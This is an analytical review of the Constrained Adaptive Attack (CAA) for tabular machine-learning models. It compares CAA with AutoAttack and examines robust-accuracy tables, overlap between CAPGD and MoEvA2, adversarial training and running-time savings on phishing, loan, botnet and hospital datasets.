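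AutoAttack combines diverse attacks for two reasons. An attack can fail badly on a particular model, and attacks that leave a model with similar accuracy may succeed on different images. One defended model kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but fell to zero under both targeted attacks. Another had a clean accuracy of 79.28%, and FAB did not lower it at all. The two APGD attacks lowered it to 39.99% and 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and the four together to 18.50%.

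In its first evaluation, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models with deterministic defences, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. The exception was a model that an earlier team had attacked using PGD with 180 restarts, which reduced robust accuracy to 52.81%, compared with 52.84% for AutoAttack. Later attacks have beaten AutoAttack on other models.

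### How far the likeness goes

AutoAttack clearly influenced CAA, though Simonetto and colleagues do not explicitly compare the two when they explain CAA's design in the CAA paper. They cite Croce and Hein for the step-size rule and the momentum weight. They also call CAA an ensemble and propose it as the "minimal test for any new defense", a phrase taken from Croce and Hein. The 2023 preprint calls AutoAttack the strongest white-box attack in the literature, but only when discussing whether attacks transfer between models. TabularBench also borrows defences from RobustBench, an image benchmark that Croce and Hein helped to create.

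The gradient-free attack has a different role in AutoAttack than in CAA. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack mainly for models with misleading gradients, although it was often the strongest attack on handwritten digits. Targeted APGD-DLR beat it on all 25 models that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at the usual limit of 8/255. In CAA, the gradient-free MoEvA2 is meant to be the stronger attack, and CAPGD runs first so that MoEvA2 can skip the easy rows. The results only partly support MoEvA2 being stronger, since CAPGD alone leaves the lower robust accuracy in ten of the 20 settings, MoEvA2 does in eight, and they tie in two. But MoEvA2 is essential on CTU, where CAPGD never succeeds.

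CAA also has a weaker claim than AutoAttack to be parameter-free. The preprint applies the term to the whole attack, while the 2024 paper reserves it for CAPGD and criticises MoEvA2 for needing many settings, such as population size and mutation rate. CAA fixes these at default values. AutoAttack does the same with the settings of FAB and Square Attack, so the claim depends on how widely the defaults work. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack's defaults on more than 50 models. MoEvA2's default of 100 generations had already proved far too low for one botnet model in 2021.

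Anyone using CAA on a new dataset must also write down its constraints, whereas AutoAttack needs only the range of valid pixel values. These constraints can contradict each other. For example, the instalment formula may require a value above the highest instalment in the training data, which the boundary constraint forbids. CAPGD's repair step would then produce a row that fails the check. Simonetto and colleagues list such conflicts as a limitation, particularly when ε is large.

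Running time influenced the choice of attacks more in CAA than in AutoAttack. Croce and Hein kept two closely related versions of APGD because each could succeed where the other failed. Simonetto and colleagues considered adding BF*, a graph-search attack for tabular data, as a third stage. They left it out because it succeeded on very few rows where CAPGD and MoEvA2 had failed, and it usually took much longer to run than either.

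## How much the combination gains in attack success

CAA breaks a row if either of its two attacks does, so combining them raises the success rate most when they succeed on different rows. If MoEvA2 broke every row that CAPGD breaks, CAA would be faster than MoEvA2 alone but would break no additional rows.

### Which rows each attack breaks

Simonetto and colleagues counted the rows that CAPGD, MoEvA2 and BF* broke across all 20 settings. They ran each attack with five random seeds and counted a row as broken if any run broke it. The same phishing address can appear up to five times in the totals, once for each model.

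| Attacks that break the row | Rows |
|---|---|
| CAPGD and MoEvA2, but not BF* | 5,299 |
| All three | 953 |
| MoEvA2 only | 953 |
| CAPGD only | 477 |
| MoEvA2 and BF*, but not CAPGD | 357 |
| BF* only | 5 |
| CAPGD and BF*, but not MoEvA2 | 3 |

MoEvA2's unique successes and the rows that all three attacks break both number 953, and the repetition is not a misprint. Simonetto and colleagues cite the first figure, and the second brings CAPGD's total to 6,732, the same as in their comparison of gradient attacks.

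MoEvA2 breaks 7,562 rows, and at least one of MoEvA2 and CAPGD breaks 8,042. Both attacks break 6,252 of those 8,042 rows, or 78%. Adding CAPGD to MoEvA2 therefore breaks 480 more rows, an increase of 6%, while adding MoEvA2 to CAPGD breaks 1,310 more, an increase of 19%.

CTU probably accounts for almost half of those 1,310 rows. Its test set has about 400 botnet rows, so MoEvA2's success rates give about 600 successes across the five models. CAPGD has no successes on CTU. On the other three datasets, the two attacks contribute more equally.

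The study counts the best of five runs, so a row counts as CAPGD's alone only if MoEvA2 failed on it all five times. Bad luck in a single run therefore can't explain the 480 such rows. But CAA runs MoEvA2 only once. Judging by the published success rates, the study attacked slightly under 1,000 rows per setting outside CTU, so CAPGD adds about 1,000 rows to an average single run of MoEvA2. Repeating MoEvA2 with new seeds would find roughly half of those, though far more slowly than CAPGD.

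BF* breaks only 1,318 rows, and the other attacks together break all but five of them. Five extra rows were too few to justify adding a third stage. BF* divides each numerical feature into 150 bins, then searches a graph of possible changes. It can handle categories and whole numbers but not relation constraints. The search has a theoretical guarantee if it finishes, but the limit of 100 iterations can stop it early.

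The count slightly favours the other two attacks, since BF* is deterministic and gains nothing from five runs. Even so, including BF* would be hard to justify. Its one large success is against TabNet on CTU, where it lowers accuracy from 96.1% to 13.0%, but MoEvA2 lowers it to zero.

### Why each attack finds rows that the other misses

One likely reason is that CAPGD satisfies equations more reliably than MoEvA2. In the 2023 preprint, CAPGD always satisfied all five equations in the loan data, while MoEvA2 usually broke two. If the model can be fooled only by changing a feature in one of those two equations, CAPGD has a clear advantage.

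That comparison used TabTransformer, but MoEvA2 still breaks more loan rows than CAPGD on that model. VIME gives better evidence on the same data, with a robust accuracy of 2.6% under CAPGD and 24.1% under MoEvA2. This is CAPGD's largest lead in any setting. When Simonetto and colleagues removed the repair step, which recomputes equations at each iteration, robust accuracy under CAPGD rose to 17.9%, so the repair step accounts for about 15 points of the 21.5-point lead.

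On the hospital data, WIDS, CAPGD beats MoEvA2 on all five models, by 3.7 to 11.2 points. Equations can't explain this lead, because removing the repair step makes almost no difference. WIDS has 186 features, and CAPGD uses the gradient to change all of them at once. MoEvA2 has to find useful combinations by chance, which may be too slow for a search of 100 generations.

On CTU the advantage is reversed. Simonetto and colleagues split its 360 relation constraints into groups and ran the attacks with only some of them in force. Two are equations with 90 features each, one for packets sent and the other for packets received. Each requires two sums to give the same total number of packets. Another 34 constraints limit packets to 1,500 bytes. The remaining 324 keep statistics in order; for example, a minimum cannot exceed a maximum. The table gives robust accuracy for two of the models.

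| Constraints in force | CAPGD, TabNet | CAPGD, VIME | CAA, VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 96.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
| The equation for sent packets | 96.1 | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| The 34 packet-size limits | 31.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The 324 ordering rules | 95.3 | 95.1 | 19.0 |
| A random tenth of the ordering rules | 43.0 | 11.3 | 0.6 |

A single equation is enough to stop CAPGD completely. The repair step can't fix violations of this equation because both sides are sums, and following the gradient changes many features at once, which almost always makes the two sides unequal. MoEvA2 does much better, probably because mutation and crossover can keep all the packet counts fixed and change other features.

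The ordering rules are easier to satisfy one by one, but hard to satisfy together. With a tenth of them applied, CAPGD succeeds on more than half of the rows that TabNet classifies correctly, and with all of them applied it succeeds on fewer than 1%. Removing only the equations or only the ordering rules doesn't help CAPGD, because either group is enough to stop it.

STG's accuracy on CTU, by contrast, stays at 95.3% under both CAPGD and CAA, whichever constraints are enforced. The constraints therefore can't explain its robustness. STG's feature-selection gates may have learned to select features that the attacker cannot change.

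### Results in the 20 settings

The next table gives robust accuracy for 10 of the 20 settings, including the extreme cases. The last column compares CAA with the more successful of CAPGD and MoEvA2.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | CAPGD | BF* | MoEvA2 | CAA | CAA's gain over its better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 93.2 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| URL | VIME | 92.5 | 56.3 | 92.2 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 6.8 |
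| URL | TabNet | 93.4 | 19.3 | 90.9 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 61.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 52.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 1.8 |
| CTU | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 0.0 |
| CTU | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WIDS | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 67.7 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 2.1 |
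| WIDS | TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 73.1 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

Simonetto and colleagues claim in their abstract that CAA outperforms all existing attacks in 17 of the 20 settings, but they write in the results section that it does best in all but one. Both counts can be right, depending on how ties are treated. CAA has the lowest robust accuracy outright in 14 settings and ties with MoEvA2 in three more, all on CTU. All the attacks tie in two other settings, TabTransformer and STG on CTU, because none of them lowers the model's accuracy. CAA loses only against STG on the loan data, where BF* reduces robust accuracy to 53.0% and CAA to 53.6%. Counting the ties with MoEvA2 as wins gives 17, and adding the two settings where no attack works gives 19.

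The paper also reports CAA's largest lead over each of the other attacks. One of the attacks that CAA combines accounts for almost all of each lead.

| CAA's largest lead | Setting | Other attack | CAA's better member | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.1 points over CAPGD | CTU, TabNet | 96.1 | 0.0 (MoEvA2) | 0.0 |
| 84.3 points over BF* | URL, TabTransformer | 93.2 | 10.9 (CAPGD) | 8.9 |
| 21.7 points over MoEvA2 | LCLD, VIME | 24.1 | 2.6 (CAPGD) | 2.4 |

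The last lead is 21.7 points, as the results section reports. The abstract gives it as 21.9, but no setting has a difference of that size. In these three settings, combining the attacks gains 0, 2.0 and 0.2 points over the better one alone.

### The gain over the better single attack

Anyone who can run CAA can also run its two attacks separately on every row and report the lower robust accuracy. This takes longer than CAA but doesn't require combining results row by row. CAA's gain in attack strength is therefore how far it reduces robust accuracy below that figure, and comparing it with just one of the attacks is a poor way to judge the combination.

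The largest gain is 6.8 points, for VIME on the phishing data. The mean gain over all 20 settings is about 1.7 points. The gain is zero for every model on CTU, and excluding CTU raises the mean to 2.2 points.

Average robust accuracy across the 20 settings is 43.0% under MoEvA2 and 49.0% under CAPGD. Choosing the better of the two attacks for each setting lowers the average to 39.4%, and CAA lowers it to 37.7%. About two-thirds of CAA's average lead over MoEvA2 therefore comes from using CAPGD in the settings where it is stronger.

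For TabNet on the hospital data, CAA reduces robust accuracy from 10.2% to 5.3%. The drop is only 4.9 points, but it nearly halves the number of rows still classified correctly. Other gains are too small to matter. For STG on the phishing data, robust accuracy is 58.2% under MoEvA2 and 58.0% under CAA, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Combining the attacks can also prevent a wrong conclusion about which model is safer. On the loan data, CAPGD makes TabTransformer look much more robust than VIME, at 27.1% against 2.6%. MoEvA2 reverses the order, with 10.7% for TabTransformer and 24.1% for VIME. An auditor who used only MoEvA2 would choose VIME, although CAPGD breaks almost all of its rows. CAA gives 7.9% for TabTransformer and 2.4% for VIME, so neither is safe. On the phishing data, the two attacks rank RLN and TabNet differently, but the models are about equally weak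 under CAA, at 10.8% and 11.0%. For comparing architectures, this consistency probably matters more than the extra 1.7 points.

How large could the gain have been? Suppose that failing on a row with one attack had no bearing on whether the other would fail. The expected robust accuracy after both attacks would then be

expected = (CAPGD's robust accuracy × MoEvA2's robust accuracy) / clean accuracy

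If the two attacks failed independently, combining them would reduce TabNet's accuracy on the phishing data to 19.3 × 17.5 / 93.4, or 3.6%. CAA actually leaves 11.0%, a gain of 6.5 points over the stronger single attack instead of 13.9.

| Setting | Better single attack | Expected if failures were independent | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabNet | 17.5 | 3.6 | 11.0 |
| URL, VIME | 56.3 | 34.4 | 49.5 |
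| LCLD, TabTransformer | 10.7 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| WIDS, TabTransformer | 48.0 | 37.6 | 45.9 |
| WIDS, TabNet | 10.2 | 1.8 | 5.3 |

The same holds for the other settings outside CTU, except for RLN on the loan data, where the figures are too close to zero to tell.

The attacks may tend to fail on the same rows for two reasons. Some rows may have no valid adversarial example within ε, so every attack must fail on them. Others may have one that is hard to reach with either attack. For TabNet on the phishing data, most of the surviving rows must be of the second kind, because a longer evolutionary search breaks nearly all of them. The figures would also fit the first explanation almost perfectly. If 10.2% of all the phishing addresses were impossible to break and the attacks failed independently on the rest, CAA would leave about 11.0% unbroken.

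### Tree-based models

Random forests and XGBoost have no gradient for CAPGD to follow, so only MoEvA2 can attack them directly. Simonetto and colleagues also tried a transfer attack, running CAA against each of the five neural networks and testing the resulting rows on the tree model. The transfer column gives the lowest robust accuracy across the five networks.

| Model | Dataset | Clean | Direct attack | Transfer attack |
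|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | URL | 96.2 | 52.7 | 72.4 |
| Random forest | LCLD | 64.3 | 22.3 | 5.3 |
| Random forest | CTU | 95.6 | 92.2 | 95.0 |
| Random forest | WIDS | 52.2 | 5.2 | 14.1 |
| XGBoost | URL | 97.4 | 27.3 | 46.7 |
| XGBoost | LCLD | 68.3 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| XGBoost | CTU | 97.3 | 76.3 | 97.1 |
| XGBoost | WIDS | 80.4 | 38.0 | 60.7 |

The direct attack is stronger in seven of the eight cases. The exception is the random forest on the loan data, where the transfer attack leaves only 5.3%, even though the attacker designed the rows to fool a different model. MoEvA2 therefore missed valid adversarial examples for at least 17% of the bad loans, despite having direct access to the random forest's scores. The loan equations may again be the cause, because CAPGD can create rows that satisfy them when it attacks a neural network.

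Transferred rows may therefore be a third source of successes. A tester could try them on the tree model first and run MoEvA2 only on the rows that the model still classifies correctly.

### Adversarially trained models

Simonetto and colleagues recommend CAA for testing defences, so its performance against defended models matters more than its performance against ordinary ones. The main defence in their experiments is adversarial training, in which the model learns to classify adversarial examples correctly. They generated these examples with PGD during training. In the preprint, the examples stayed within a limit of 4/255 and did not have to obey the domain constraints.

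Of the two papers, only the preprint reports each attack separately on these models. It uses the three-stage version of CAA, which starts with CPGD. The table gives robust accuracy for the six adversarially trained models outside CTU.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | CPGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | RLN | 95.2 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 56.3 | 56.2 |
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.9 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
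| URL | VIME | 93.4 | 78.9 | 79.6 | 70.0 | 69.7 |
| LCLD | RLN | 70.7 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 74.5 | 72.9 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| LCLD | VIME | 65.4 | 25.3 | 51.7 | 22.6 | 14.7 |

After adversarial training, CAA makes a substantial gain only against VIME on the loan data, where the model's accuracy under attack is 22.6% with MoEvA2 and 14.7% with CAA. On the other five models CAA gains at most half a point, and on the three CTU models it gains nothing. Before adversarial training, CAA gained 9.4 points over the best single attack against both RLN and TabTransformer on the phishing data.

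PGD follows the gradient, so training on the examples it generates mainly protects against other gradient-based attacks. For RLN on the phishing data, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 26.6% to 82.1% under CAPGD, but only from 23.6% to 56.3% under MoEvA2. A tester who relied on CAPGD alone would have overestimated the defence. MoEvA2 has much the same role in the combination as Square Attack has in AutoAttack, which is to find adversarial examples when a model's gradients mislead the other attacks.

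The preprint used an earlier and weaker CAPGD, but the improved version apparently contributes no more on the phishing data. The three phishing models have the same clean accuracy in both papers, so they are probably the same models. The 2024 version of CAA reduces their accuracy to 56.2%, 56.7% and 69.8%, at most 0.2 points lower than MoEvA2 alone did in 2023.

The 2024 paper extends the test to all 20 settings but reports only CAA's results. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, and an asterisk marks a model whose clean accuracy collapsed during adversarial training.

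| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME | STG | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 93.9 → 56.7 | 95.2 → 56.2 | 93.4 → 69.8 | 94.3 → 90.0 | 99.5 → 91.8 |
| LCLD | 73.9 → 70.3 | 69.5 → 63.0 | 65.5 → 10.4 | 15.6 → 12.1* | 0.0 → 0.0* |
| CTU | 95.3 → 95.3 | 97.3 → 97.1 | 95.1 → 94.0 | 95.1 → 95.1 | 0.2 → 0.2* |
| WIDS | 77.3 → 65.1 | 78.0 → 66.6 | 72.1 → 52.1 | 62.6 → 45.2 | 98.4 → 58.4 |

The results for the three models with an asterisk don't measure CAA's strength, because those models already misclassified almost every row in the attacked class. STG on the hospital data is a milder case. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 15 points and raised CAA's success rate on the rows that the model still classified correctly from 18% to 28%.

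Adversarial training helps the defender in several of the other cases. It raises RLN's robust accuracy on the loan data from zero to 63.0% with no loss of clean accuracy, and VIME's on CTU from 40.8% to 94.0%. VIME remains very weak on the loan data, at 10.4%, and gains less than two points on the hospital data.

After adversarial training, TabNet's clean accuracy fell to almost zero on two datasets, which suggests that it almost never predicts the attacked class there. It rose to 99.5% and 98.4% on the other two, but these high figures are suspicious too. The 98.4% is the share of patients who died that TabNet recognised, up from 79.7% before adversarial training. TabNet could now be predicting death for nearly everyone, but this can't be checked because the published figures don't include the patients who survived.

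The same problem affects two stronger defences in the paper, which add artificial training data to adversarial training. One uses Cutmix, which combines parts of existing examples, and the other uses CT-GAN, a neural network that generates new rows. With CT-GAN, the robust accuracy of VIME on the loan data rises from 10.4% to 76.8%, yet the ordinary version of VIME recognises only 67.0% of the same bad loans before any attack. On the hospital data, RLN, VIME and TabNet all reach 100.0% robust accuracy, while the ordinary models have clean accuracies of 72.3% to 79.7%. Such a large improvement in predicting death is unlikely, so these models probably label almost every patient as dying, which leaves CAA with very few predictions to change.

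## How much running time the cascade saves

CAPGD and MoEvA2 often break the same rows, which limits how much CAA gains in attack success. But the overlap helps with running time, because CAA skips the slow MoEvA2 search on every row CAPGD breaks, even if the search would have succeeded too. This arrangement, in which only the failures go on to a slower stage, is called a cascade. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), a later study that uses CAA, gives the same reason for the order of the attacks.

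### The cost formula and the break-even point

Let T_G be the time CAPGD takes on all the attacked rows, T_S the time MoEvA2 would take on the same rows, and *s* the share of rows that survive CAPGD. MoEvA2 runs the same number of generations on every row, so its time should be roughly proportional to the number of rows. Applied to the whole sample, the earlier formula for the average cost per row becomes

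T_CAA ≈ T_G + s · T_S

This is less than T_S, the time for MoEvA2 alone, whenever

1 − s > T_G / T_S

The left side is the share of rows that CAPGD breaks, and the right side is CAPGD's running time as a fraction of MoEvA2's. If CAPGD takes a tenth as long as MoEvA2, the cascade saves time only when CAPGD breaks more than a tenth of the rows.

Simonetto and colleagues report that CAPGD is 75 times faster than MoEvA2. This matches the times for TabTransformer on the phishing data, where CAPGD takes 1 second and MoEvA2 takes 75. At that ratio, the break-even point is 1/75, or about 1.3%, so the cascade saves time if CAPGD breaks at least 14 rows in 1,000. Since the published times are in whole seconds, the true ratio could be from about 50 to 150.

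It is also the highest ratio in the 20 settings. The lowest is 11, for RLN on CTU, and the median is about 23. At the median, running CAPGD first saves time if it breaks more than 4.3% of the attacked rows. On three of the four datasets, it breaks at least 16% in every setting. On CTU it breaks none, so running it only adds time.

CAPGD's advantage over MoEvA2 is even larger when counted in passes through the network instead of running time. MoEvA2 makes 10,000 passes per row and CAPGD about 40, a ratio of 250 to 1, which puts the break-even point at 0.4%. The measured ratio of running times is much lower, perhaps because CAPGD must also compute the gradients of the penalties, and because set-up is a larger share of a run that lasts only a second or two.

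### Measured times

Simonetto and colleagues ran the attacks on 32 cores with 64 GB of memory, a quarter of a cluster node with two AMD Epyc 7H12 processors. The totals below are the sums of their published times, in seconds, for the five models on each dataset.

| Dataset | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | CAA compared with MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 14 | 474 | 218 | 54% less |
| LCLD | 14 | 351 | 186 | 47% less |
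| WIDS | 16 | 306 | 223 | 27% less |
| CTU | 29 | 565 | 639 | 13% more |
| All 20 settings | 73 | 1,696 | 1,266 | 25% less |

Over all 20 settings, CAA takes a quarter less time than MoEvA2, saving about seven minutes out of 28. Excluding CTU, it saves 45%. CAA also breaks more rows than MoEvA2 alone, so it is fairer to compare it with running both the gradient attack and MoEvA2 on every row and combining their successes. CAA takes 28% less than the 1,769 seconds that would require.

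The abstract's claim that CAA is "up to five times faster than MOEVA" comes from RLN on the loan data, where MOEVA takes 50 seconds and CAA takes 10. CAPGD breaks all but 0.3% of the attacked rows there. CAA's time has a standard deviation of 3 seconds in this case, so the factor of five is approximate. The next largest speed-up is 4.4 times, for TabTransformer on the phishing data, where the time falls from 75 seconds to 17.

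Savings are much smaller where CAPGD is weak. For STG on the phishing data, CAPGD fails on 78% of the attacked rows, and the running time falls only from 90 seconds to 73. On CTU, CAA is 8% to 16% slower for all five models. The worst case is TabNet, which takes 182 seconds instead of 157.

Simonetto and colleagues also report that CAA is up to 418 times faster than BF\*, the graph-search attack. The largest gap is for TabNet on the hospital data, where BF\* takes 10,472 seconds (almost three hours) and CAA takes 25 seconds. BF\* gains little from the extra time, since the model's robust accuracy is still 73.1% afterwards. That run accounts for almost half of the roughly six hours BF\* takes across all 20 settings. In the median setting, CAA is about six times faster than BF\*.

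BF\* is faster than CAA in three settings: VIME and STG on the phishing data, and RLN on CTU, where it takes 12 seconds and CAA takes 112. But it breaks almost no rows in any of the three, so its speed is of little use.

### Why CAA takes longer than the formula predicts

The cost formula can be checked against the measured times, because the published robust accuracies give the share of rows that survive CAPGD. For TabTransformer on the phishing data, clean accuracy is 93.6% and CAPGD leaves 10.9%, so *s* is 10.9 / 93.6, or 11.6%. The formula predicts

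1 + 0.116 × 75 ≈ 10 seconds

CAA actually takes 17. The table compares the prediction with the measured time in seven settings. All times are in seconds.

| Dataset | Model | Rows surviving CAPGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA, predicted | CAA, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 11.6% | 1 | 75 | 10 | 17 |
| URL | STG | 77.8% | 2 | 90 | 72 | 73 |
| LCLD | RLN | 0.3% | 1 | 50 | 1 | 10 |
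| LCLD | TabTransformer | 39.0% | 5 | 124 | 53 | 83 |
| CTU | TabNet | 100% | 7 | 157 | 164 | 182 |
| WIDS | STG | 83.9% | 3 | 64 | 57 | 59 |
| WIDS | TabNet | 12.8% | 5 | 77 | 15 | 25 |

The prediction is too low in all 20 settings, by about 9 seconds on average. Simonetto and colleagues don't discuss the difference, so any explanation is an inference from the published figures.

Part of it is probably overhead that the separate timings leave out. The clearest evidence is from CTU, where every row survives CAPGD and CAA therefore runs both attacks in full. CAA's time should equal the sum of the two attacks' separate times, but it is 5 to 18 seconds longer. CAA checks the rows three times, before the attacks and after each one, and each check on CTU evaluates 360 relation constraints.

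Parallel execution could explain some of the rest. If MoEvA2 spreads the rows over 32 cores, a handful of surviving rows will leave most of the cores idle. For RLN on the loan data, the sample probably contained about 650 loans that the model classified correctly. Attacking 650 loans in 50 seconds on 32 cores takes roughly 2.5 seconds of one core's time per loan. Even a single surviving loan would add about 2.5 seconds, whereas the formula gives less than a tenth of a second. Six or seven of CAA's 10 seconds would still have to be overhead.

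Neither explanation seems to fully account for TabTransformer's result on the loan data, where CAA takes 30 seconds longer than predicted. On the other four loan models the difference is between 4 and 13 seconds.

The 2023 preprint fits the formula much better. For TabTransformer on the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues reported that the two gradient attacks, CPGD and CAPGD, left 56.7% of the rows for MoEvA2. MoEvA2 alone took 126.2 seconds, so the formula predicts about 74 seconds for CAA, including 2.5 seconds for the gradient attacks. CAA actually took 73.3 seconds. On CTU, it took slightly less time than the sum of its three attacks' separate running times.

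The extra time therefore seems to have come from a change in the code or in how the team measured running time. CAPGD's time on three of the CTU models fell from 33 seconds in the preprint to 17 in the later paper, even though the later version starts from two points instead of one. CAA's extra time over MoEvA2 on the same models rose from 27 seconds to 35. The later CAPGD timings may leave out work that CAA's timings include, such as checking constraints.

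Whatever its cause, the overhead raises the share of rows CAPGD must break before CAA saves any time. Across the 20 settings, CAPGD's successes should remove 40% of MoEvA2's work, but CAPGD and the overhead together add back about 15% of MoEvA2's time, which leaves the net saving of 25%. CAPGD therefore has to break about 15% of the rows on average before CAA is faster, although this varies between settings. For STG on the hospital data, CAPGD breaks 16% of the rows, and CAA takes 59 seconds instead of 64.

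The saving could be greater on larger samples if the overhead grows more slowly than the number of rows. The full loan test set has about 61,000 bad loans, and RLN classifies about 42,000 of them correctly. At the measured rate, MoEvA2 would need almost an hour to attack them all. The formula predicts just over a minute for CAA, plus overhead. Nobody has published a measurement at that scale.

### Savings on adversarially trained models

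CAA saves much less time on adversarially trained models, which have learned to resist gradient attacks. Only the preprint reports running times for these models, and its version of CAA runs CPGD before CAPGD. The table compares their running times with those for ordinary models, in seconds.

| Dataset | Model | Ordinary, MoEvA2 | Ordinary, CAA | Adversarially trained, MoEvA2 | Adversarially trained, CAA |
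|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | RLN | 77 | 16 | 79 | 67 |
| URL | TabTransformer | 77 | 14 | 73 | 62 |
| URL | VIME | 76 | 44 | 75 | 62 |
| LCLD | RLN | 54 | 6 | 59 | 52 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 126 | 73 | 129 | 126 |
| LCLD | VIME | 52 | 11 | 53 | 19 |
| CTU | All three | 320 | 347 | 318 | 350 |
| All | All nine | 783 | 512 | 786 | 738 |

CAA saves 35% of MoEvA2's time on the nine ordinary models but only 6% on the adversarially trained ones. Excluding CTU, it saves 64% and 17%, respectively. MoEvA2 takes about the same time on both groups, since it runs for 100 generations however robust the model is. CAA saves less on the adversarially trained models because its gradient attacks succeed on fewer rows, so more rows need the full search.

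VIME on the loan data is the exception. Adversarial training left it weak against gradient attacks, and CPGD alone broke 61% of the rows the model classified correctly. CAA takes 19 seconds on this model instead of 53. That accounts for 33 of the 80 seconds CAA saves on the six adversarially trained models outside CTU.

Some of the smaller savings may not be real. For the adversarially trained RLN on the loan data, CPGD and CAPGD together broke at most 3% of the attacked rows. Skipping those rows should save less than 2 seconds, and the two gradient attacks take about 4, so CAA should have been slightly slower than MoEvA2 alone. But it was 8 seconds faster. The standard deviations are 2 to 4 seconds, so variation between runs could explain much of this gap, as well as differences of a few seconds elsewhere in the table.

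A defence that stops gradient attacks also removes most of the cascade's speed advantage, so anyone using CAA to test a new defence should expect it to take nearly as long as MoEvA2 alone. Dropping MoEvA2 to save time would be risky, because on four of the nine adversarially trained models it breaks many rows that the gradient attacks miss.

### Comparisons still missing

Simonetto and colleagues compare CAA with a version of MoEvA2 that always runs for 100 generations, even if it finds a valid adversarial example in the first few. A simpler way to save time would be to stop the search on each row as soon as it succeeds. In the 2021 experiments on loans, MoEvA2 had already succeeded on 84% of the rows after 12 generations. If it had stopped on those rows and run for 100 generations on the others, it would have averaged at most

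0.84 × 12 + 0.16 × 100 ≈ 26 generations

per row. That would cut the search by about three-quarters, compared with the 47% that CAA saves on the loan data. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2021 experiments used a different network and a smaller perturbation limit, and checking for success in every generation would take some time of its own.

A cascade could also use early stopping in its second stage, but the two savings would not simply add up. MoEvA2 can also break most of the rows that CAPGD breaks, and many of those are probably easy rows where its search would stop early anyway. On those rows, CAPGD would save only a short search instead of a full one. Neither version of the CAA study tests this, so the published savings are relative to a fixed-length search, not the fastest search available.

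The hardware also limits the evidence. Both versions of the study describe the same type of cluster node and mention no graphics processor. A graphics processor can work on many rows at once and might speed up the two attacks by different amounts, which would move the break-even point. Running times also depend on the model. On the phishing data, MoEvA2 takes 165 seconds against TabNet and 70 to 90 against the other four models, while CAPGD takes 8 seconds against TabNet and 1 or 2 against the others.

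The timings also apply only to the default budgets. Running MoEvA2 for 1,000 generations instead of 100 would multiply T_S by about ten and leave T_G unchanged. For TabTransformer on the phishing data, the break-even point would fall from 1.3% to 0.13%, and each row that CAPGD broke would save about ten times as much time. As the search gets longer, the share of time saved approaches the share of rows that CAPGD breaks, which is 88% for this model and zero for every model on CTU.

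## What happens when the attack gets a larger budget

All the results so far use one default budget of 10 CAPGD iterations, 100 MoEvA2 generations and a perturbation limit, ε, of 0.5. Worst-case robust accuracy does not depend on how long CAA searches, so if a longer search at the same ε makes the model misclassify more rows, the default figure was too high by at least the resulting drop in accuracy. If the longer search finds no more such rows, the default figure may be correct, or both searches may have missed the same adversarial examples.

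Image researchers have long used tests of this kind to catch weak attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist drawn from evaluations that later turned out to be wrong. One item is to double the number of iterations and confirm that the success rate does not rise. The paper calls its list "neither necessary nor sufficient", so a failed check is a reason to investigate but does not prove the evaluation wrong.

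### More generations for MoEvA2

Simonetto and colleagues reran CAA with MoEvA2 set to 50, 200 and 1,000 generations, leaving CAPGD and ε at their defaults. The table gives robust accuracy for nine of the 20 settings.

| Dataset | Model | 50 | 100 (default) | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| CTU | VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| CTU | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
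| URL | VIME | 53.8 | 49.5 | 34.7 | 28.5 |
| URL | STG | 64.5 | 58.0 | 48.2 | 43.7 |
| URL | TabNet | 14.0 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| WIDS | TabTransformer | 46.5 | 45.9 | 44.8 | 41.2 |
| WIDS | TabNet | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 10.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 10.5 |

The most striking case is RLN on the botnet data, which has a robust accuracy of 94.0% at the default budget, but the attack succeeds on every row with 1,000 generations. The doubling test would have revealed this if it had started from 100 generations. Doubling from 50 to 100 lowers robust accuracy by only 1.8 points, which a tester could easily mistake for convergence.

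Robust accuracy can fall this suddenly because it changes only when a row crosses the model's decision threshold. MoEvA2 may steadily lower the botnet probability for 100 generations without changing robust accuracy, and then many similar rows cross at about the same time. Plotting the average probability after each generation would show whether the search was still making progress. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar plot of the model's loss for gradient attacks.

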